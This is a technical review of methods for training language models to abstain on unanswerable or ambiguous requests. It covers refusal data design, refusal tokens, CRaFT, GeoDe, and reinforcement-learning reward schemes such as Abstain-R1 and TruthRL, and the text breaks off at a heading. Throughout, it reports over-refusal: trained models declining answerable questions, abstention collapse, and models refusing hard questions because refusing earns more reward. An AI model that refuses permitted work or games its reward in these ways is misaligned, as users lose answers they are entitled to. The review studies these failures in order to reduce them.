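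Deleting the answer from a passage makes the passage shorter and may leave it beginning with a "she" that refers to nobody. A model could learn to refuse whenever a passage is short or broken, without checking for the answer. Deleting an irrelevant sentence from the answerable copy makes this shortcut less useful. Substituted passages have a similar weakness if they come from unrelated subjects, because the model can compare the topics of the question and passage instead of looking for the answer.

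Developers should also check the answerable examples. *slm125m-live-sft · cautious*, the card for a 125-million-parameter model on the Hugging Face website, describes a useful filter. The model's developer used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and answers about legal and financial texts, then had a language model quote the passage supporting each answer. The developer used a simple text search to find and drop 969 examples whose quotation didn't exist in the source. Without that search, the training set could have contained hundreds of unsupported answers presented as supported.

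### Pairs that differ in one detail

A matched pair consists of a clear request and a version that lacks one deciding detail. If the prescription is known, the model should answer "She weighs 22 pounds. How much prednisone should I give her?" If the word "pounds" is removed, the model should ask about the unit. To make a pair, the developer starts with the clear request, finds the detail that rules out other readings, and removes or blurs it. A labeller then writes out the possible readings, as in the specification, to confirm that the edited request is ambiguous and the original is not.

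Subject, length and tone are almost identical within the pair, so the model cannot use them to decide when to ask. It could still learn to ask a question whenever a number has no unit. A third request guards against this: "She weighs 22. Can she have a piece of carrot?" The unit is missing here too, but the answer doesn't depend on it.

Software can make these edits with little effort, but the results don't always make sense. In *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026) left out of their training data a set of questions in which a program had swapped an invented term for a real one, because the swap could produce faulty grammar or nonsense. A human check on a sample of pairs seems necessary.

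Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of this method in *Refusal Tokens*, although they used similar requests rather than exact pairs. After they trained Llama 3 8B on a general chat dataset and about 10,000 refusals from CoCoNot, it refused 31.8% of the harmless requests in CoCoNot's evaluation set. Adding about 1,000 answerable requests that resembled the refused ones to the training data lowered this to 18.2%, but correct refusals of incomplete requests also fell, from 92.4% to 86.6%.

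In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues generated about 2,000 questions from news published after the model's training data ended and about 2,000 from earlier news. They trained the model to refuse the later questions and answer the earlier ones. When they used only the refusals, the model also began to refuse about 15% of TriviaQA questions, up from almost none. Adding the answerable news questions prevented this. Even 200 news refusals, mixed into a general dataset without the answerable news questions, raised refusal rates on other subjects.

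### Invented terms

Developers who train on invented terms, like those in PhantomBench, don't have to test what each model knows. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel built HypoTermInstruct this way, a dataset of 31,487 responses to 11,151 questions. They started with 909 invented terms and searched for each one on Google, Bing and Brave and in Dolma, a large collection of training text. The searches also covered variants in word order and hyphenation, and left 676 terms. Llama 3.1 405B then wrote the questions, many of which combined an invented term with a real one.

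Three large models wrote answers that explained the real term and said that the invented one did not appear to exist. An automatic check rejected answers that omitted either term, treated the invented one as real or said the real one did not exist. The training questions covered 16 topics, and the researchers reserved four more for validation and testing, with no terms shared between the sets.

To measure the effect, they trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, with 100 combinations of settings. They ran each combination twice, once with only ordinary instruction data and once with about 13% of that data replaced by 8,961 of the new examples. The resulting 800 runs, in 400 matched pairs, make this test unusually thorough for work on abstention. The table gives the median change in percentage points.

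| Starting model | Invented-term test | Accuracy of generated facts (FactScore) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The same examples changed Gemma's behaviour substantially but hardly affected Llama's. Gains outside the invented-term test were small for both models, so most of what Gemma learned may apply only to questions like those in its training data. Testing on new topics does not rule this out. The same process produced the training and test terms, so a model could learn that names in the style of "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology" tend to be fake.

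Explicit refusals of questions about real terms rose by 0.1 to 1.8 points, but answers that ignored the terms became rarer, so the models gave substantive answers slightly more often overall. The drop in safety was statistically significant only for the base models. HypoTermInstruct contains no refusals of harmful requests, and Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest the models learned to be as helpful as possible whenever they recognised the subject.

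To look for the new behaviour inside the models, they also trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell real from invented terms using the models' internal activations. The probes worked better once the models had been trained, especially in the later layers. The direction that separated real from invented terms was almost at right angles to the directions for factual knowledge and for safety, with average cosines between −0.015 and 0.021. The researchers take this as evidence that a model can learn to admit ignorance without losing knowledge.

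The angles are weak evidence for that reading, though it is plausible. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the width of Gemma 3 4B, typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02, so unrelated directions would give much the same result. The base models' safety scores fell regardless.

### Why the trained model refuses too much

The 125-million-parameter model shows that training a model to refuse unanswerable questions can also make it refuse answerable ones. Its developer first trained it on 15,000 synthetic questions about supplied passages, then made a "cautious" version by adding 40,000 human-written examples from SQuAD v2, a reading test. Of these, 13,351 were unanswerable from their passages. In a sample of the test, the cautious model refused 80.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 15.1%, and 55.1% of the answerable ones, up from 17.2%. About 42% of its refusals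 were of answerable questions.

Unanswerable examples from SQuAD v2 made up only about a quarter of the training data, so a model can learn to refuse too often even when such examples are a minority. On legal and financial passages, the share of the model's answers that were unsupported by the text barely changed, from 62.8% to 62.5%. The developer concludes that the extra data taught the model to decline without improving its reading. These are self-reported results from one hobby-scale model, far smaller than most models in use, but larger models show the same pattern.

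The way supervised fine-tuning scores a model is part of the explanation. Suppose 40% of the questions in a group are labelled "I don't know", and the model cannot tell which of the questions it knows the answer to. The loss is lowest when the model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 on each question. That probability stays whole because every refusal uses the same phrase, but the remaining 0.6 is split among the possible answers. If two answers are equally likely, each gets 0.3. "I don't know" is then the most probable reply, so the model always gives it at temperature zero.

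Zhu and colleagues identify two ways in which the training data make this worse. One is static conflict, in which similar questions receive opposite labels. They compared questions by their vectors in the model's last hidden layer. When labels were based only on correctness, many questions labelled "I don't know" had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with a question that kept its answer. When two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference between questions can change whether the model's answer is correct, which reverses the label. The model cannot satisfy both labels and ends up refusing some questions it could have answered.

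The other cause is a dynamic conflict, in which a label becomes outdated because training changes what the model can answer. To observe this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. The probability it gave the right option rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where it had been below 0.5. These questions were still labelled "I don't know", so training penalized the model for answering them. The figure probably overstates the problem, because it includes questions that stayed below the 0.5 cut-off, such as one that rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

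Static conflict need not count against matched pairs, which deliberately give opposite labels to similar requests, because the model can learn the reason for the labels from the text. For example, "22 pounds" has a unit and "22" does not. By contrast, if the model answers one film question correctly four times in ten and another six times in ten, their opposite labels may reflect only sampling luck.

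### Filtering and weighting the labels

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to address both conflicts. It first measures the model's correctness and certainty on each question. For open questions, certainty is how similar the ten sampled answers are to one another. CRaFT then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the questions with the highest scores, a step they call rehearsal, and tests the copy on the full set. It discards any question below the cut-off whose correctness rose during rehearsal. From the rest, it selects the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown questions with the least consistent answers, and fine-tunes the original model on these.

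Because CRaFT prefers to train refusals on questions the model answers inconsistently, it tends to leave out those where the model repeats the same wrong answer, such as a wrong date given ten times. These questions produce the most convincing errors. The published algorithm also keeps a refusal only if correctness fell during rehearsal. Read literally, this excludes every question the model never answered correctly before rehearsal, but a caption elsewhere in the paper suggests excluding only questions on which correctness rose.

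The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct do not match the description of CRaFT as a cure for over-refusal. In the "plain" rows of the table, the labels depend only on correctness.

| Test and training | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original model | 66.8% | 33.1% | 0.1% |
| MMLU, plain | 63.9% | 21.6% | 14.5% |
| MMLU, CRaFT | 53.3% | 9.6% | 37.1% |
| TriviaQA, original model | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
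| TriviaQA, plain | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| TriviaQA, CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT refused more than the plain method on both tests. It also gave fewer correct answers and more refusals in seven of the eight comparisons that Zhu and colleagues ran with two models on four tests. Their composite score improved in all eight because it deducts heavily for wrong answers, about two points each for Llama 3 on MMLU. On that test, CRaFT reduced correct answers by 10.6 percentage points and wrong answers by 12. This is a good trade if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good, as with a question about a drug dose, but a poor one if the main complaint is that the model refuses too often.

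It is also unclear how much each filter contributes. For Llama 3 on MMLU, each filter improved the composite score, and using both worked best. But selecting by certainty alone did slightly better than the full method for Llama 2 on MMLU, and worse than the plain method for Llama 3 on TriviaQA.

An and colleagues use the model's activations to find doubtful labels. Their method, GeoDe, trains a linear probe on 10,000 questions to predict from these activations whether the model will answer correctly. The signed distance from the boundary between known and unknown is (w·x + b)/‖w‖, where x is the vector of activations, w is the vector of the probe's weights and b is a constant. A large positive value means that the model probably knows the answer, and a large negative value means that it probably doesn't. GeoDe applies the probe to the remaining questions, keeps only the quarter farthest from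 the boundary and labels them by the side they fall on.

The probe's accuracy supports this selection, since it ranked known above unknown questions barely better than chance for the questions nearest the boundary. Training Qwen3-8B on the farthest quarter gave a combined score of 77.6 on TriviaQA, compared with 74.6 for a middle quarter and 73.2 for the nearest. Plain R-Tuning scored 75.0, so the benefit over standard practice was under three points. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% lowered the score to 68.1, presumably because too few examples remained. An and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned labels did not remove the central trade-off.

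*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* reports the largest reduction in wrongly expressed doubt. After R-Tuning, Llama 3.2 3B attached the "don't know" token to 73.3% and 70.7% of its correct answers on two datasets it had not trained on. After knowledge-weighted tuning, it did so for 19.7% and 17.1%. The model still gives the answer before the token, but a service that hid answers marked this way would turn these cases into false refusals.

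The published precision and accuracy figures imply that, on the same two datasets, the weighted model marked only about 55% of its wrong answers with the token, compared with over 90% for R-Tuning. Much of the improvement therefore came from expressing doubt less often. But the token also became more informative. On general questions of the kind used in training, 92% of the answers that carried it were wrong, compared with 80% under R-Tuning.

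Most of the change seems to come from requiring zero correct answers before adding the token, rather than from the weights. On those general questions, R-Tuning added the token to 50.2% of correct answers, the new rule with equal weights to 22.3%, and the full method to 11.4%. A developer could adopt the stricter rule first and add the weights later.

### Refusal tokens

Retraining a model each time it refuses too much or too little is slow, so Jain and colleagues made the refusal rate adjustable by adding two special tokens to the model's vocabulary. During training, every refusal begins with the refusal token and every other response begins with the answering token. The trained model therefore starts each response by assigning a probability to refusing, and the rest of the response usually matches the first token.

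The developer sets a threshold T, and the software inserts the refusal token whenever the token's probability exceeds T. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.3 after a dosing message that doesn't include a weight, it will refuse with a threshold of 0.2 but answer with a threshold of 0.5. The developer can test many thresholds in an afternoon without retraining. The probability may not be an accurate estimate of risk, so the developer should check the threshold on separate data.

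In the CoCoNot experiment, training with the tokens lowered false refusals from 18.2% to 13.3% and raised correct refusals in every class, even before any threshold was applied. This happened only when the training data included near misses. Without near misses, false refusals stayed at about 32%.

Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised the share of incomplete requests caught from 90.7% to 95.0%, but it also raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Changing the threshold trades missed requests for false refusals and cannot make the model better at telling the cases apart. To adjust one class without the others, Jain and colleagues also trained a separate token for each of CoCoNot's five classes. Lowering the thresholds for two of them raised correct refusals of indeterminate requests from 85.6% to 93.6%, while false refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Jain and colleagues chose these thresholds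 using the evaluation questions, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

A response does not always match the token it begins with. In one test, 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal token went on to answer, many of them giving an opinion the user had requested after a disclaimer. Of the 323 that began with the answering token, 46 refused. Software that reads only the token would misclassify all 75.

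Jain and colleagues place the token first, so the model must choose it before writing any of the answer. Knowledge-weighted tuning places it last, which worked better in that method's experiments, possibly because the model can then use the text of a doubtful answer when choosing the token. A token at the end suits a pipeline that can withhold the whole response. If words appear on screen as the model produces them, the user will read an invented dose before the warning arrives.

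### Choosing the mix

The share of refusals in the training data affects how often the model refuses, even when a request's wording gives some evidence of whether it is answerable. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of refusals and answers, and requests with a certain wording are three times as likely to be answerable as not. A well-fitted model refuses those requests with probability 0.25. If refusals outnumber answers four to one, the odds of refusing rise from 1/3 to 4/3, and the probability becomes 0.57. With one refusal for every nine answers, it falls to about 0.04.

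Zhu and colleagues used four refusals for each answer in both CRaFT and the plain method, which probably contributed to the high refusal rates of both. An and colleagues varied the share of answered questions while keeping the total at 20,000 examples. As that share grew, correct and wrong answers both rose. No ratio suits every use, but a developer could reasonably start near the share of refusals expected in practice, then add more until the model wrongly refuses too many requests.

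Ordinary examples, such as summaries, emails and plain factual questions, keep the model from learning simply to decline. They made up about 87% of the mix in the HypoTermInstruct runs, where general knowledge scores fell by less than half a point. Jain and colleagues likewise found almost no change in their average over several general tests, which was 0.619 with chat data alone and 0.620 after adding refusals, near misses and the tokens. The ordinary portion should include refusals of harmful requests, especially for a base model, because safety declined in the HypoTermInstruct runs. It should also include underspecified questions about supplied text, because Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that having too few of them caused Tülu 3's abstention to fall.

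There is less evidence on how to word refusals. The CRaFT and GeoDe experiments used one phrase, "I don't know", which is easy to count. But it concentrates the probability of refusing in a single reply and doesn't tell the user what is missing. A refusal that names the missing detail has to be specific to the request, so the model should be less likely to give it in response to every question. This is a reasonable guess, because none of these experiments changed the wording alone. A practical compromise is to begin each refusal with a fixed phrase or special token that software can recognise, followed by text specific to the request.

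The wording of a request can also reveal whether its target is a refusal. If every unanswerable question comes from one dataset and every answerable one from another, the model can learn to recognise the dataset. One check is to train a simple classifier on only word counts and request length, and see how well it predicts which requests have a refusal as their target. If it does well on requests that are supposed to differ only in meaning, the training set contains a shortcut. A second check is to test the model on questions from a source not used in training. Testing on new passages of a familiar kind can also reveal problems. The 125-million-parameter model had trained on legal and financial texts, but a test on new passages of that kind showed a weakness that was not apparent from its SQuAD v2 scores.

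### Running the training

The training itself is straightforward. Software puts each request in the model's usual chat format and computes the loss only on the response, so that the model does not learn to write ambiguous questions. Three passes over the data are common. Zhu and colleagues used three passes with LoRA at rank 64 and a learning rate of 0.0002 for their multiple-choice questions, while An and colleagues used three passes with a learning rate of 0.00001. Published settings are only a starting point, and the learning rate varied a thousandfold across the HypoTermInstruct runs.

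A control run is more informative than another round of tuning. It uses the same settings and number of examples, but replaces the refusals with ordinary data. Comparing only with the original model would not separate the effect of the refusals from that of fine-tuning in general. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 TriviaQA answers with no refusals, its share of correct answers on that test fell from 66.8% to 55.0%.

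After each pass through the training data, the developer should save a copy of the model and measure its correct and false refusals on requests kept out of training. The copy with the lowest loss may not be the best, because wrongly refusing a question and slightly rewording a refusal raise the loss in much the same way. If the trained model can answer many of the questions it refuses when it is told to answer, some labels probably no longer match what it knows. Sampling answers to those questions again and retraining from the original model takes less work than the full CRaFT procedure, though its benefit is untested.

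Labels based on which factual questions a model can answer correctly apply only to that model. Moving from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3-4B means sampling answers to every factual question again, because the new model can answer different ones. Matched pairs and requests with deleted evidence or invented terms can mostly be reused unchanged, although HypoTermInstruct's results for Gemma and Llama suggest that the same examples may have very different effects on different models.

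## Reinforcement learning and the design of the reward

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model replies to copy, whereas reinforcement learning scores replies the model writes itself, so the developer has to decide how to score each outcome. In mathematics training, a correct final answer usually scores 1 and everything else scores 0, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than "I don't know". The model learns to guess, and then also guesses on problems that have no answer.

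### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how reinforcement finetuning changed the refusal rates of four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition maths problems, and added to every problem an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. All four models refused unanswerable problems less often after training, a loss that Song and colleagues call the hallucination tax. On a set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterwards, and the other three ended at 1% or less.

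To offset it, they built a dataset called Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM). OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote DeepScaleR problems to make them unsolvable, for example by deleting a condition, making one vague or removing the question itself. One rewrite changed the numbers from 1 to 2015, in a problem about subsets, to "some positive integers". Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 and judged 87% of o3-mini's rewrites successful, compared with 67% of GPT-4o's. About one SUM example in eight may therefore reward the model for refusing a problem it could have solved. The two researchers' agreement was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.52), because it can take real mathematical work to show that a competition problem has no answer.

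Song and colleagues then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with SUM rewrites and gave 1 point for refusing those. The table compares the two versions of each trained model.

| Model | Refusals, SUM test | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, school maths (GSM8K) | Accuracy, 2023 competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
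| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The three larger models learned to refuse with a modest loss of accuracy. The competition has only 40 problems, so a fall of 10 points there is a difference of four problems. The smallest model hardly changed until SUM made up 30% of its training data, when it refused about 90% of unanswerable questions, so 10% may not be enough for a model of that size.

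Song and colleagues tested only SelfAware's unanswerable questions, and all their accuracy tests were in maths. A model that had begun to refuse every factual question would have scored just as well. The SelfAware results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear to be that refusal learned in maths carries over to general knowledge.

### Group-relative policy optimisation

Song and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second network to predict the score that a reply should expect. Much of the later work on abstention uses group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which saves memory by comparing replies with one another instead. For each question, it works as follows:

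1. The model writes a group of replies.
2. An automatic check gives each reply a score.
3. The software subtracts the group's mean score from each reply's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the reply's advantage.
4. The update makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It limits the size of each step and adds a penalty, called the KL penalty, for moving far from a frozen copy of the starting model.

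Suppose a model replies five times to the dosing message that omits the dog's weight. Three replies give a dose and score 0. One says only "I don't know" and scores 0.3, and one says "I don't know" and asks for the weight, which scores 1. The mean score is 0.26 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. Each reply that gives a dose has an advantage of −0.67, the bare refusal has an advantage of 0.10, and the reply that asks for the weight has an advantage of 1.91.

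If all five replies had given a dose, they would all have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. A model that never abstains during training can't learn that abstaining scores higher. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, which said "I don't know" to only 0.03% of a set of open maths problems. Reinforcement learning raised its correct answers from 46% to 66% but left it with no abstentions.

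Jha and colleagues avoided this problem by first fine-tuning the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model abstained on 39% of the problems. Its wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and its correct ones fell from 46% to 35%. Placing the refusals on questions the model had got wrong worked less well, which they attribute to the larger number of refusals, about 60% of the data.

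### Abstain-R1

The most informative experiment on a small model is *Abstain-R1*, because it varies the parts of the method separately. It first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 4,600 worked examples written by DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. It then ran 100 steps of GRPO on SUM, with about 30% unanswerable problems and 70% answerable ones. The GRPO stage took roughly 20 GPU-hours on four A100s.

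The reward depends on whether the question has an answer:

| Reply | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right account of what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", with a wrong account or none | −1 | 0.3 |

A properly formatted reply always earns another point. The description of what is missing can be a question to the user or an explanation. A 3-billion-parameter verifier compares this description with a reference written in advance.

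The table gives results on Abstain-Test, a set of about 2,900 questions from eight subjects. The last column is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model both abstained and correctly identified the problem.

| Version | Accuracy on answerable questions | False refusal rate | Correct refusal rate | Problem identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
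| Original model with five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| More supervised fine-tuning, no reinforcement learning | 47.1% | 24.1% | 78.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No extra reward for identifying the problem | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
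| No penalty for false refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Full method | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full method raised correct refusals from 9.4% to 68.1%, while false refusals rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. The model refused correctly more often than any larger model in the comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 (52.2%). Part of this lead comes from training on similar examples, since the developers drew Abstain-Test from the same sources as the training data. They also used scores on part of the test to choose among saved versions of the fine-tuned model.

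The original model is a weak baseline. It refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones, so its refusals were worse than random. Putting five examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised its correct refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%, which is 85% of the gain from the full method. Training still did better on every measure in the table, but a fair comparison with the original model also includes the prompted result.

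The version trained without unanswerable questions reproduced the hallucination tax, with the best accuracy in the table and almost no refusals. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage refused nearly as many unanswerable questions as the full method, with far fewer false refusals, but it rarely identified the problem with a question. A developer who needs only a signal for software to stop might reasonably prefer this simpler version. A service that has to ask users for missing details needs the supervised stage.

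The false refusal rate also changed very differently across subjects, which the average does not show. In maths, the subject used for the reinforcement learning, false refusals fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. On world knowledge questions, they rose from 21.5% to 39.0%, and accuracy fell from 42.5% to 37.0%. The model wrongly refused half of the fact-checking questions it could have attempted. On medical questions, correct refusals rose from 0% to 53%, and false refusals rose from 5% to 11%.

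### When refusing pays

A short calculation explains much of this table. Let u be the chance that a question is unanswerable, p the chance that the model would answer it correctly if it is answerable, and c the penalty for a false refusal. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average. Refusing and correctly identifying the problem earns u − c(1 − u). Refusing therefore earns more when

u/(1 − u) > c + p.

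With the penalty of 1 in the full method, refusing pays when u/(1 − u) exceeds 1 + p. Without the penalty, it pays when u/(1 − u) exceeds p. For a bare refusal, which earns only 0.3, the right-hand side is (c + p)/0.3. These are the cut-offs for u when p is 0.6:

| Penalty for a false refusal | Refusal that identifies the problem | Bare refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
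| 1 | 0.62 | 0.84 |

Removing the penalty lowers the cut-off from 0.62 to 0.38, so the model gets more reward by refusing many questions that are probably answerable. In the experiment, removing it raised correct refusals to 82.4% and false refusals to 36.2%, as the calculation suggests. One result doesn't match the calculation, because a penalty of 0.5 gave 63.9% correct refusals, fewer than the 68.1% with a penalty of 1. This gap may be variation between training runs.

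The penalty for refusing answerable questions matters most when questions are difficult. If a model would get a question right one time in ten, then without a penalty, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering once the chance that the question is unanswerable passes 9%. The model can then increase its reward by refusing whatever looks hard, without checking whether anything is missing. With a penalty of 1, refusing has the higher expected reward only if the question is more likely than not to be unanswerable.

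Song and colleagues used no such penalty, which may explain why Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on answerable maths questions fell from about 0.36 to 0.25 as the share of unanswerable questions rose from none to 50%. If 10% of questions are unanswerable, a model that cannot tell which ones they are gains by refusing those it would answer correctly less than 11% of the time. If 50% are unanswerable, it gains by refusing every question.

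When a question certainly has an answer, the reward in *Abstain-R1* gives −1 for refusing and 0 for a wrong answer, so the model should guess even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. This incentive is sensible when a request omits necessary information, such as the dog's weight, but bad when the model may not know the answer, as when someone asks who directed an obscure film. Training with this reward could partly undo earlier training that taught a model to say "I don't know" about facts it lacks.

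### Refusing when the documents lack the answer

The calculation also applies to questions about supplied documents. In *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on BeerQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They used three versions of the questions: with only the supporting passages, with those passages mixed among irrelevant ones, and with only irrelevant passages. For the third version, the correct output was a fixed refusal string.

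Their method, RSRR, adds a reward for relevant reasoning. A separate 7-billion-parameter model scores how relevant the reasoning is to the question, then scores each document the same way. The reward is the reasoning's score minus that of the most relevant document, so copying one passage gains nothing. Reasoning that combines two passages can score higher than either. RSRR also rewards correct outputs, good format and general writing quality. The table shows averages over four datasets, three of which the model had not trained on.

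| Measure | Original model | PPO without the relevance reward | RSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct refusals when the evidence is missing | 62.7% | 94.6% | 90.3% |
| False refusals, supporting passages only | 9.9% | 35.9% | 28.2% |
| False refusals, with irrelevant passages added | 17.0% | 46.9% | 36.3% |
| Accuracy, supporting passages only | 43.3% | 48.5% | 54.4% |
| Accuracy, with irrelevant passages added | 40.0% | 44.1% | 53.5% |

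The version without the relevance reward correctly refused most often when evidence was missing, partly because it refused more often overall. Adding the relevance reward lowered correct refusals by about four points, but it also lowered false refusals by eight to eleven points and improved accuracy. Even so, RSRR's false refusal rate was nearly three times the original model's with supporting passages only, and about twice as high with irrelevant passages added. These figures come from the paper's tables. The abstract reports relative gains of 43.3% in refusal accuracy and 39.8% with distracting documents, but the gains calculated from the tables are 44% and 34%.

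False refusals stayed low on BeerQA, rising from 7.5% to 8.8% when the model received only the supporting passages. On StrategyQA, where a question often depends on a step that no passage states, they rose from 9.2% to 54.6%. With distracting documents, the reported figure is 85.6%. This can't be a share of all the questions, because the model answered 34.5% of them correctly, but it may be a share of the errors. Either way, training on one dataset produced a model that was much too cautious on another.

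The correctness reward probably contributed to this. It added between 3 and 7 points for a correct output, depending on the stage of training, and subtracted the same amount for any incorrect one, so it penalised a false refusal no more than a wrong answer. As in *Abstain-R1* without its penalty, refusing has the higher expected score when u/(1 − u) exceeds p. Rajapakse and de Rijke defend the caution as intentional for high-stakes uses. A developer who wants less caution could penalise a false refusal more than a wrong answer to an answerable question.

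### Paying for admitted ignorance

A developer can reward a model for recognising its own ignorance by scoring the outcome, without asking whether the question is answerable in principle. *TruthRL* (2025) uses 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, abstaining then becomes more likely whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in a group. If abstentions and wrong answers both scored 0, they would have the same advantage, and the model could not learn to prefer one to the other.

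Jha and colleagues varied the score for "I don't know" on multiple-choice medical questions. If that score is r, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. This is a version of the confidence threshold used for labelling. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, in that order.

| Score for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
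|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

Each question had four possible answers, so a random guess was right a quarter of the time. When abstaining scored −0.5, guessing was never worse than abstaining, and neither model abstained. When the score was raised to 0.3, Qwen's wrong answers fell to 10.3%, and it was right on 82% of the questions it attempted. The same score made Granite refuse every question. The test had only about 100 questions, but a change from 7% to 78% between two neighbouring settings is far too large to be chance.

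*KARL* (2026) calls this result abstention collapse. On hard questions, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so the updates keep favouring abstention, and the tendency spreads to questions that the model can answer. In the analysis by Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, the gradient from the reward and the gradient from the KL penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, are both proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001, so training does little to bring back a model that has almost stopped answering.

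Their proof covers a simpler decision mechanism than a full language model. But in tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, abstention spread within ten training steps to questions the model could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually began to recover.

The analysis also finds that collapse can occur only if answering every question scores worse on average than refusing every question. The results of Jha and colleagues fit this condition well. Answering everything would have earned Granite about −0.06 per question and Qwen 0.35. When abstention earned 0 or more, refusing everything scored better for Granite, and it largely or completely stopped answering. For Qwen, answering everything scored slightly better even when abstention earned 0.3, and it kept answering most questions. A developer can make this comparison before training, using only the original model's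 accuracy.

GRPO can also change the penalty the developer chose. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −3, so that the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. In a group of eight replies with one answer and seven abstentions, dividing by the standard deviation gives the answer an advantage of √7, about 2.65, if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. This reduces the effective penalty from 3 to 1 and lowers the threshold to 50%. Che and colleagues find that this happens whenever answers become so rare that a group seldom contains more than one.

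One proposed remedy, *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how the sampled replies to a question compare. It beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets. Another, UCPO, uses only groups of replies that contain both a correct and an incorrect answer, as described in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). This excludes the groups made up of errors and abstentions that, according to *KARL*, cause the collapse.

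Che and colleagues go further and remove abstention from training. Their model answers every question and reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a bonus for being correct. The first term is highest on average when c equals the true probability that the answer is correct. In use, software withholds any answer whose confidence falls below the threshold. Because the model never abstains during training, it gets feedback on an answer to every question. The method doesn't teach it to ask for a missing detail, so it suits gaps in knowledge better than ambiguous requests.

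### Rewarding shorter reasoning

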